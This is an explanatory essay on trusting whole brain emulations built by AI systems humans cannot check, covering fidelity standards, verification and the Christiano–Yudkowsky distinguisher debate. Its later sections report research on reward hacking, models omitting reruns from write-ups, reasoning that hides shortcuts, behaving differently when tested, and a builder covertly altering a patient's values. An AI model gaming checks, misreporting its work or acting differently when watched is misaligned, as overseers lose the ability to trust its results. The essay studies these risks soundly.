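# Trusting brain emulations built by AI systems that humans cannot check

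## Brain emulation and the builder that cannot be checked

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough that running it would carry on that brain's activity, with its memories, skills and ways of deciding. No one has built one of a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap whose definitions researchers still use, describes a plan to scan a brain's structure in detail, then write software that models it closely enough to behave in essentially the same way. Many people call this mind uploading.

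The roadmap assumes that human scientists will do the work. An AI system far more capable than they are, or a group of such systems, here called the builder, might do it instead, and people might be unable to follow how. Anyone who had to rely on the emulation, such as a patient considering the procedure, a family or a court, would have to judge whether it was a copy of the person from little more than the finished emulation and whatever the builder chose to show.

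### From brain to running model

Brains work through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes the brain as a vast relay from sensation to action. Each neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends what it extracts along another branched fibre, the axon. Synapses are the contact points where one neuron acts on the next. A single neuron can have thousands of partners, many of them far away, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and trillions of synapses. A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

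*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from a living brain to an emulation. Researchers first record the living brain's activity. Electrodes can record electrical signals from hundreds to thousands of cells, and microscopes can film many more if the neurons carry a molecule that glows when they are active. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the network responds. These recordings help set the emulation's parameters and provide a standard to test it against afterwards.

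Mapping the structure destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Software lines up the images and then assigns each point to a neuron, a step called segmentation. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people look for these errors and correct them, a step called proofreading.

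The wiring map leaves out most of the chemistry that determines how synapses and neurons behave, because electron microscopy shows very little of it. This chemistry includes the transmitter a synapse releases, the receptors that detect it, and the ion channels that make a cell more or less excitable. Modellers have to assign these properties cell by cell, using molecular labels or recordings where they exist and inference elsewhere. They then write equations for each neuron, which can range from a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold to a detailed model of currents through ion channels. They also need rules for how synapses change with use, or the model cannot learn. Last, they connect the network to a real or simulated body, which turns its output into speech or movement and feeds back signals from light, sound and hormones.

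Nothing in this sequence requires anyone to understand how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly hypothesize that a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus local rules that update its state from moment to moment, should be enough. They allow that people might know every part and interaction and still have no idea how these add up to intelligence. Not needing that understanding makes the project conceivable for human scientists. It also means that a correct emulation would come without an explanation, as an enormous collection of numbers, and so would a subtly bad one.

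### The same answers for different reasons

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches a system's outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

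*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the brain if its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's when both start from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as the brain's *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This excludes a model that works differently inside but whose output function *G* happens to produce the right outputs. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent model would drift from the original in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom soften the definition to allow for that.

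Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. The diary contains too little information to identify the brain that produced it, since many different brains could have written the same pages.

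The contrast slightly overstates the advantage of emulations, which exists only where the builder actually measured the trace. Suppose the scan damaged the synapses that held the memory and the builder guessed at them. The emulation would be no better placed than the diary model to answer that question, and it would answer with the same confidence. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Whether it is faithful, meaning close enough to the original in every respect that matters for the purpose, is a separate matter, and someone has to specify those respects.

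### What a superintelligent builder would add

On present data, emulating a human brain is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once; the best attempts reach about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

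Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, so size alone is not the obstacle. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes an 86-billion-neuron model that a group at Fudan University ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Its connections were mostly guessed, because the group extrapolated them from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show a single cell.

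Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could take another 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, pooled from many brains rather than copies of anyone. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, also put human emulation "a few decades away".

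AI might shorten this, though perhaps by less than expected. Schons points out that much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and is optimistic about AI-driven biology, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but will likely take more than five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

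These doubts about speed also suggest that a superintelligent builder's greatest advantage would be in inference. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue that the fidelity of a brain model depends fundamentally on how much of the living brain people can measure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, and want methods that infer a neuron's function from its structure and molecules. Jain and Lichtman propose training machine-learning models to estimate missing properties such as synaptic strengths. So people already plan to rely on learned inference where the data run out. A much more capable builder could infer much more, using regularities across brains that no person has noticed or could state.

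People might not be able to follow the builder's work even with its full cooperation. Jain and Lichtman argue that evolution has left nervous systems too full of odd tweaks for any simple explanation that a human could read. They propose that successfully predicting a circuit's behaviour should count as understanding it. By that standard, people could "understand" an emulation without knowing how the builder arrived at any of its parts.

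### Filled gaps, altered values, imitation

In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, framed the problem as an order to an AI to upload a particular human and run the result. He worried that a tiny systematic error in how the AI models serotonin, a chemical that modulates many brain circuits, might turn the person into a psychopath. The order could go wrong in at least two other ways.

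The builder may fill gaps in the scan with plausible guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly planned for this, because cutting and imaging always lose some data. One instrument of the time damaged strips up to 5 micrometres wide between neighbouring columns of tissue, about a hundred times the width of the thinnest axons. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed replacing lost data with the likeliest interpretation and, where large volumes were missing, generating generic neurons and connections from statistical models. They wanted the whole network to work as before, and for a small loss that may well succeed. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2014) describes an extreme case, "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligence rebuilds a dead person from brain scans, video, writings and other people's testimony. He is hopeful that known constraints on how human minds are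 built would let it go a long way. But the same constraints would make a wrong guess look right, because a builder that knows what human brains are like will fill a gap with typical human structure whether or not this person's brain had it.

Another failure is an emulation that has the person's memories and manner but altered values. It might care a little less about strangers, for example, or defer a little more to AI systems. Yudkowsky's serotonin case shows how this could happen by accident, and a builder with aims of its own could do it on purpose.

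The builder may instead deliver an imitation, a model that behaves like the person without reproducing the processes that made the person behave that way. This would be like the diary model, but trained on much better material, the scan itself. What is lost depends partly on philosophical questions about consciousness. Chalmers argues that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a computer with the same organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. That argument gives no reason to think an imitation with a different organisation would be conscious, however well it talks.

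The three can vary separately, so a test for one may reveal nothing about another. Quizzing an emulation on its past could expose invented memories but miss a changed conscience. An imitation might express exactly the right values in every conversation anyone thinks to have with it. An emulation with altered values might match the scan at every synapse if the whole change were in one global setting.

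### Why checking may not be easier than building

People can often check work they could not have done themselves. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a minute is enough to confirm that every digit appears once in each row, column and box and that the printed clues are unchanged. The checker doesn't need to trust the solver or know how the solver did it. If brain emulations could be checked this way, it would be much less worrying that humans cannot check the AI systems that build them.

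Humans can check parts of the job. Someone can compare the builder's tracing of a stretch of axon with the image, or test whether the model predicts a recording that the builder never saw. But this checking is already very expensive. Schons quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, Schons reports, and at that rate 86 billion human neurons would need about 1.7 billion working years. Software is rapidly taking over this work, which saves money by replacing the human proofreaders.

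Checking a sudoku also depends on rules that define a correct solution. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main challenges for brain emulation, even in animals, and they leave the preservation of personality outside their scope. Yudkowsky thinks any such criterion has to draw on human values. For example, a brain could be described as a device for computing whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even. A copy that got this wrong would fail to reproduce that function, but nobody cares about that function.

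Destructive scanning uses up the brain, so an emulation can't be checked against the original the way a sudoku solution can be checked against its clues. To save storage, Sandberg and Bostrom considered discarding the raw images once software had extracted the wiring. They saw that this was risky because a human brain is valuable as an individual, and noted that some methods keep the slices so they can be re-examined. Even then, no one can record the living person again. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts the unlimited retries scientists usually get with problems where the first critical try has to work. For the person being scanned, destructive scanning seems to be the second kind of problem.

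Yudkowsky points out that an emulated brain could pass every small check and still be wrong as a whole, unlike a sudoku, which is right if every row, column and box is right. Each simulated synapse might deviate by less than the natural noise and pass inspection, but if they all release slightly more serotonin, the combined effect could be a different character.

Running the whole emulation and watching it could remedy this, but if emulations are conscious, every trial run may create a person and every shutdown may end one. A builder that tested millions of candidates for ten seconds each might do this millions of times. Yudkowsky would therefore much prefer a standard of faithfulness that can be checked on individual neurons and synapses, or at most on a couple of interacting columns of cortex, so that no one has to run a whole brain to verify the method. Such local checks, however, miss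 a skew shared by every part.

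## What a faithful copy would have to preserve

Whether a skew shared by every part matters depends on what people want the emulation for. Yudkowsky builds that dependence into the problem itself. Take a physical process *D*, such as one person's brain working in a specified environment, that would produce something of great value if it ran for long enough. A computer runs a substitute, *S_D*, faster than the original could go. The substitute is adequate if using it in place of *D* gives nearly the same value:

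|*V*(*D*) − *V*(*S_D*)| < *ε*

Here *V* is the value people can expect from the process, given what they use it for, and *ε* (epsilon) is the discrepancy they will accept.

Suppose someone uploads a mathematician to get proofs, and the copy no longer cares about the mathematician's children. The copy may still be adequate as a source of proofs, but the family would call it a disaster. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, argues that the criteria for success follow from the purpose. For medical uses, where the patient's sense of self has to survive, Koene adds that the criteria also depend on what one assumes a mind is.

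An AI could apply Yudkowsky's definition directly only if it knew everything people value about a brain, which is a lot to put into an instruction. He therefore hopes for a cruder standard that is simpler to state, which he calls faithfulness. It would forbid a small serotonin shift that turns someone into a psychopath, but also many changes that nobody would mind. It must still allow some inaccuracy, because a model that tracked every quark would run too slowly to be useful.

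### Why the exact course of a brain is out of reach

A very strict standard would require the emulation and the brain to do the same thing at every moment, given the same starting state and inputs. Chaos rules this out, because small differences keep multiplying in a chaotic system. If, for illustration, a difference doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the signal in about three seconds. A scan a thousand times more precise would delay this by about one second. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that a system of three neurons can become chaotic, and an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it had sensed.

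The living brain would fail this test too. If it restarted from the same state with slightly different random noise in its cells, it would soon behave differently, but it would still be the same person's brain. So Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. They suggest that if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from one of the original's possible futures.

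On this standard, the emulation can choose tea on a Tuesday when the person would have chosen coffee, as long as it doesn't choose tea far more often than the person would have. But behaviour has endless features whose frequencies one could compare, and somebody has to decide which of them count.

Calling something a function of the brain is already a judgement about what is worth keeping, as Yudkowsky's odd-or-even example showed. Requiring a copy to preserve the brain's functional properties, meaning whatever the brain computes, therefore depends on that judgement. Nobody would have to make it if an emulation could reproduce every output exactly, but chaos prevents that.

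### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Yudkowsky's local standard, which applies only up to the scale of a couple of cortical columns (small vertical clusters of neurons), is meant to avoid this problem. There is less to disagree about at that scale, and nobody would have to explain to the AI which high-level features of a mind are worth preserving.

Sandberg and Bostrom make a related assumption, which they call scale separation, that at some level of detail the brain's larger and slower behaviour stops depending on its finer workings. This is true of lasers, where physicists can predict how the light builds up and decays without following each atom, but not of turbulent fluids. Nobody has shown which of the two a brain resembles, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles a turbulent fluid.

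Even if the right level exists, small errors at that level can add up, as Yudkowsky himself objects. How much they add up depends on whether they lean in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each contribute one unit, for a total of 10,000. If a model gets each synapse wrong by about 1 percent, independently and at random, the errors mostly cancel. The typical error in a sum of *n* independent terms grows only as √*n*, so the total is off by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 unit, or 0.01 percent. If every synapse is instead 1 percent too strong, nothing cancels, and the total is off by 100 units, or 1 percent. A checker who inspects synapses one at a time and tolerates errors of around 1 percent would rate the two models about equally accurate, even though the error in the second model's total is 100 times larger.

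The difference between independent and shared errors grows with the number of synapses. Across a trillion synapses, independent 1 percent errors would shift the total by about one part in a hundred million, while a shared 1 percent error would still shift it by 1 percent.

Errors smaller than the brain's own noise may therefore not be harmless. If that noise is 1 percent per synapse and independent, the total in the first example varies by only 0.01 percent. A shared error of half a percent is smaller than the noise at each synapse, but it shifts the total by half a percent, which is fifty times the total's normal variation. Yudkowsky extends the worry even to disturbances of a single phonon (the smallest unit of vibration in a material) per neuron.

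A checker could catch the simplest kind of skew by averaging the signed errors instead of counting how many synapses pass. Over 10,000 synapses, the random part of that average shrinks to about 0.01 percent, so a shift of 1 percent would stand out. But the checker would need the true values, which the scan often doesn't contain.

The checker also has to average over the right group. Suppose 5,000 of the synapses push the neuron towards one choice and 5,000 push it towards another, so that it is evenly balanced. Make the first group 1 percent stronger and the second 1 percent weaker. The average error is exactly zero, but the neuron now receives 5,050 units one way and 4,950 the other. That is a tilt of 100 units, where random errors would have left about one. To find it, someone has to suspect already that the difference between those two groups matters, which is the kind of judgement the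 local standard was supposed to make unnecessary. (Real neurons also have thresholds and feedback, which can shrink a tilt like this or magnify it.)

Shared errors already occur in simulations. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes one caused by the way computers handle time. A simulation advances in small steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons start firing in sync when they shouldn't. The false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter. The paper also mentions a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, a chemical that, like serotonin, modulates many circuits. Studies have associated a common variant of the gene with better working memory, so a modest difference in brain chemistry may be enough to change how well someone thinks.

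Extending this to a superintelligent builder requires a small further inference. If the builder estimated synaptic strengths across the brain with a single learned rule, it would repeat the rule's mistakes at every synapse they affected.

### A judge as capable as the builder

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different standard, that the model should be hard to tell from the original by inputs and outputs alone. Ideally, the distinguisher trying to tell them apart would be as competent as the system that built the model, and the builder would be trying to fool it. Nobody would have to list in advance which features of a person count, because the distinguisher would look for any difference. Christiano thought this standard already answered the worry about chaos. A distinguisher can't predict the brain's exact course any better than the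 builder can, so it can't identify the model just because the model and the brain diverge.

Machine-learning researchers have trained generative models by having one network produce samples while another tries to spot the fakes. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, from Christiano's writings on AI control, describes this as a game. A human and an AI imitator both perform a task, and an AI evaluator guesses which result came from whom. The evaluator gains a point when it is right and loses one when it is wrong, and the imitator's score is the reverse. They play until one of them is stuck. If the evaluator is stuck, the imitation is as good as that evaluator can judge. Experiments with such networks suggest that the training works only if the two sides stay roughly equal in ability. In Christiano's version, the human helps by doing the task in a way the AI can copy. A person who wants a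 faithful emulation can't help in this way, because the copy is supposed to match them as they are.

Christiano expected Yudkowsky to be unconvinced. He was inclined to think that a powerful agent would probably find it easy to detect a difference that really mattered, but he guessed that Yudkowsky would call this problem "way too hard to count on".

Yudkowsky later detailed doubts of this sort in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. The critique is about AI systems that imitate people to do useful work, but several of its points also apply to emulations. As far as Yudkowsky can see, the distinguisher that judges the imitation has to be at least as smart as the imitator, and people have to be able to trust it. They would then need one trustworthy superintelligence to vet another, and anyone who knew how to get the first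 could ask it to build the emulation instead. If humans were the judges, an emulation could pass despite faults they can't detect.

Yudkowsky also asks what it means for an imperfect imitation to be "near" the original. He would still largely trust a copy if people knew for certain that its only flaw was being five IQ points duller. He would not trust one merely because its outputs were numerically close to the original's, since a clever adversary could fit something harmful into small differences. Christiano agrees that nobody should rely on perfect imitation, and puts more hope in overseers who can inspect a model's reasoning.

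The two also disagreed about how much evidence a distinguisher would need. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that detecting a dishonest imitator would take millions of samples of real human behaviour, each a person thinking for a day. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, it would take a small number of samples for each dishonest imitator. If scanning destroys the brain, the only samples available are those recorded beforehand.

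A trusted and well-supplied distinguisher could still rely on an unimportant difference between the copy and the original. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. The distinguisher learns that whoever collects a star is human. The AI, trained to satisfy the distinguisher, chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. An emulation would have similar giveaways from its first minute, such as remarking that it no longer has a body, and trying to remove them might make the copy worse.

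A more basic limitation is that a distinguisher judging only by inputs and outputs, however good, can't tell an emulation from an imitation that gives the same outputs by other means. Christiano considered also letting it see simulated measurements from inside the model, but doubted this would really help. Perhaps it wouldn't help someone who only wants the answers the person would have given, but a patient hoping to survive the procedure has more reason to care what happens inside the model.

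### Three working standards

Researchers planning actual emulations have proposed criteria that a laboratory could come closer to applying. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange theirs in levels. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. The higher levels concern a running model.

| Level | What the emulation must do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
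| 3. Functional | Produce basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep | Everything that makes the brain one person's |
| 4. Species generic | Show the full range of human behaviour and learning | It could be someone else |
| 5. Individual | Be more like the original brain than like any other, and keep most memories and skills | Some memories invented, values slightly altered |
| 6a. Social role | Fill a human role; at the limit, people who know the person can't tell the difference | It could be an imitation |
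| 6b. Mind | Have conscious experience of the same kind | No agreed test exists |
| 6c. Personal identity | Be a true continuation of the person | No agreed test exists |

Level 5 requires less than a family might assume, because the emulation only has to resemble the original brain more than it resembles anyone else's. If the builder made a generous person slightly colder, the result would still resemble that person far more than anyone else, and it would pass. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the three highest criteria as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They say it isn't obvious to what extent an emulation that reached levels 4 and 5 would also meet those criteria.

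*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) defines a minimum standard called the minimal brain emulation. The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, and represent the diversity of cell types. Each neuron must be at least a point neuron, a unit with no spatial extent that adds up its inputs and fires, and the model's time resolution must be fine enough to capture individual firings. "Whole brain" here means at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. In a human, the remaining 5 percent would be about 4.3 billion neurons.

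This standard rules out the language model trained on a diary, however well it talks, because that model contains no map of anyone's synapses. But it doesn't require plasticity, the way synapses change with experience, so a model that could never form a new memory might qualify. Nor does it require neuromodulation, the adjustment of whole circuits by chemicals such as serotonin. A model with no serotonin at all could therefore meet the definition, although Yudkowsky worried about a model whose serotonin was only slightly wrong.

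*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) uses a stricter working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback, neurons modelled in several compartments, and a virtual body. These additions would exclude the model without serotonin. They wouldn't exclude one whose serotonin was set a little too high, because the definition requires certain mechanisms to be present but doesn't require their settings to match this person's. Schons notes that no official definition exists, and that how much accuracy is needed to preserve someone's identity is "absolutely unclear".

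Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the correspondence between the person and the emulation, and propose to measure it by comparing the profiles of the two across a large battery of tests. Some tests measure network activity, such as how often and how regularly neurons fire, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are psychological, such as the N-back task, in which the subject watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever the current one matches the letter shown, say, three steps earlier. Linssen and Koene would add questions about private memories and tests of skill in the person's own field. Because the aim is a match, an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

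Because these tests run the whole system, they can reveal faults that no inspection of its parts would find. A brain-wide chemical shift might show up in someone's concentration or reaction times even if every synapse had passed inspection. But there is no standard set of tests, and nobody has settled which tests overlap, which are missing, or how closely two scores must match. The network measures are also hard to interpret, because researchers can't yet generally read meaning from patterns of firing. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". An emulation could pass with an invented memory that no question touched on, or by imitating the person well enough to get the right scores.

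Altered values are especially hard to detect with this approach. Linssen and Koene expect uploading to change people's personality, needs, desires and goals, because it changes their existence so radically. So a faithful emulation and a tampered one might drift from the old scores in much the same way. They suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, before new experiences have had much effect. That would help if psychological tests can measure values finely enough.

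### The cost of testing whole minds

Yudkowsky's moral worry about trial runs, which he calls "mindcrime", applies to both the distinguisher and the test batteries, because comparing behaviour requires running the emulation. In the distinguisher game, the imitator improves through many attempts, and each attempt at a human emulation could be a whole human mind.

The same difficulty affects ordinary engineering practice. To check technical settings, Linssen and Koene recommend running alternative versions of a model with different time steps or numerical precision, which they say is easy. This raises no moral problem for present simulations, but each alternative version of a human emulation might be another person, and some would run at deliberately coarse settings. Linssen and Koene warn, in discussing cheaper grades of emulation, that low fidelity could predispose people to mental disorders,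 including new ones. An emulation that fails as a copy of a particular patient can still be a person, and Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems.

One compromise would be to do as much of the checking as possible on small circuits, measuring the average error as well as the number of errors, and to run a whole human emulation only when those checks could reveal nothing more. With so few whole-brain runs, there would be little chance to notice a fault that appears only in a whole mind.

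## How a capable builder could deliver the wrong thing

With so few runs of a whole human emulation, people would have to know in advance which faults to look for. Those faults depend on what the builder was trying to do. The builder may try to copy the person accurately but have to guess. It may aim for a high score on the tests or for what it considers good for the person, or it may serve its own ends or those of whoever controls it.

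A patient might be a retired nurse who is slow to trust people in authority. She once reported her hospital for concealing errors, and ever since she has read contracts twice and asked officials for documents. Nobody knows how a brain stores this kind of wariness. It probably depends on particular memories, the strengths of many synapses, and chemical settings that affect how strongly she reacts to a threat. A builder could change any of these without changing her voice, her jokes or her nursing skills.

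### Guessing in good faith

Suppose the builder wants an accurate copy, but the scan doesn't show how strongly some of the nurse's synapses act. Where the builder has little evidence, it guesses based on what is typical of other people. The nurse is warier than most, so her copy will tend to be more trusting than she is. If a patient trusted officials more than most people do, the same kind of guessing would tend to make the copy too wary.

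A clinic that had emulated several hundred people might notice this, because patients who started far above or below the average would have moved towards it, while the average itself stayed the same. Unreliable questionnaires produce the same pattern, so the clinic would need to compare it with the change in people who took the test twice without being scanned. For a single patient, the clinic would have only the builder's record of which values it measured and which it inferred. An honest builder would hand over that record, but it could run to trillions of entries, and nobody could tell which of them affect distrust.

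A builder might also unintentionally pass on some of its own leanings. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that language models can do this to one another, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks the teacher's.

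A builder may pass on something cruder than a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 42 percent of answers, and students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so someone who tested an emulation only for the builder's known leanings might miss the trait it had picked up.

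The effect has limits, but researchers disagree about what they are. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common method called LoRA that takes little compute, and not when they retrained the whole model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer after retraining a whole model, though a small one. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in about 50 percent when the test began with the same instruction as the training, and in 13 percent when the instruction was missing.

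Tang and colleagues also varied how closely teacher and student were related. When both started as the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14 percent did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two other model families.

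These experiments involve language models and mostly simple preferences. They give little reason to expect leakage into an emulation that runs equations for individual neurons and shares no network with the builder. There is more reason to expect it in an imitation, because the easiest way to make one might be to train a copy of the builder to talk like the nurse, and transfer is strongest between copies of the same model.

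### Working for the score

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the clinic tells the builder to maximise a fidelity score, which measures the nurse's distrust of officials using twenty questions she answered before the scan. The builder can earn full marks on those questions by storing her answers. The emulation will then say it distrusts officials but sign any document an official gives it.

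A builder can also game a score much more subtly. Suppose it makes 1,000 candidate emulations, all equally faithful, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer will land about 6.5 points above its true level. With a million candidates, the gap grows to nearly 10 points. If the builder delivers only the highest scorer, the clinic sees an excellent score for an emulation that is no more faithful than the others.

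Current AI systems already do something close to this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed, and Fable's gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

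Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. They say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful or borrowed. Epoch's researchers discovered the omissions by checking the work themselves, which people might be unable to do with an emulation. People could still give the winning candidate fresh tests to see whether it had won by luck. Fresh tests of the same kind wouldn't help if the builder had exploited a lasting weakness in them, such as a failure to distinguish professing distrust from acting on it.

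People can also check the builder's working notes, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's full safety report, which adds that hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61 percent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where the grading system had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

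This was one small run, not part of any production model. But if the same thing happened with a builder, and a clinic marked it down for every shortcut it admitted, the builder's notes would mention fewer shortcuts and its copies would be no better. The shortcuts might still be detectable in the builder's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in current models.

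This problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if they behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

### Knowing a test from the real thing

One recent model, Fable 5.2, may cheat less when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

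Fable 5.2 had also looked unusually honest across the wider set of planted tasks, cheating about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. But on closer inspection, it had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, and it cheated on an ordinary task whose grading had accidental flaws. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

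Better-established results show that models can often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use with accuracy well above chance. Adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one real one, the detector would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

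A model can register internally that it is being tested and rarely mention it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, accepts that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it hasn't noticed. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

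A builder with the same ability could tell a rehearsal from a real commission, and would find it easy if the rehearsals used mice. It might build the mouse's emulation, which people can compare with recordings, more carefully than the nurse's.

### Improving the patient

A builder might also change the nurse for her own good. Her distrust has kept her awake, ended friendships, and once delayed a treatment she needed. A builder that gave weight to her welfare might reduce it slightly, much as a surgeon might remove a cyst found during another operation. But the same trait led her to report the hospital, and she may consider it her best quality.

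If the builder made an emulated nurse more trusting than the original, asking her about it afterwards would tell us little. She would probably be content with the change and less inclined to suspect that anyone had made it.

A patient would want some changes, such as repairing the effects of a stroke, but it can be hard to tell which changes those are. Dementia, for example, often makes people suspicious. If the nurse had early dementia, an order to copy her brain exactly would preserve the disease, while an order to restore her earlier self would leave the builder to decide how much of her distrust came from the disease.

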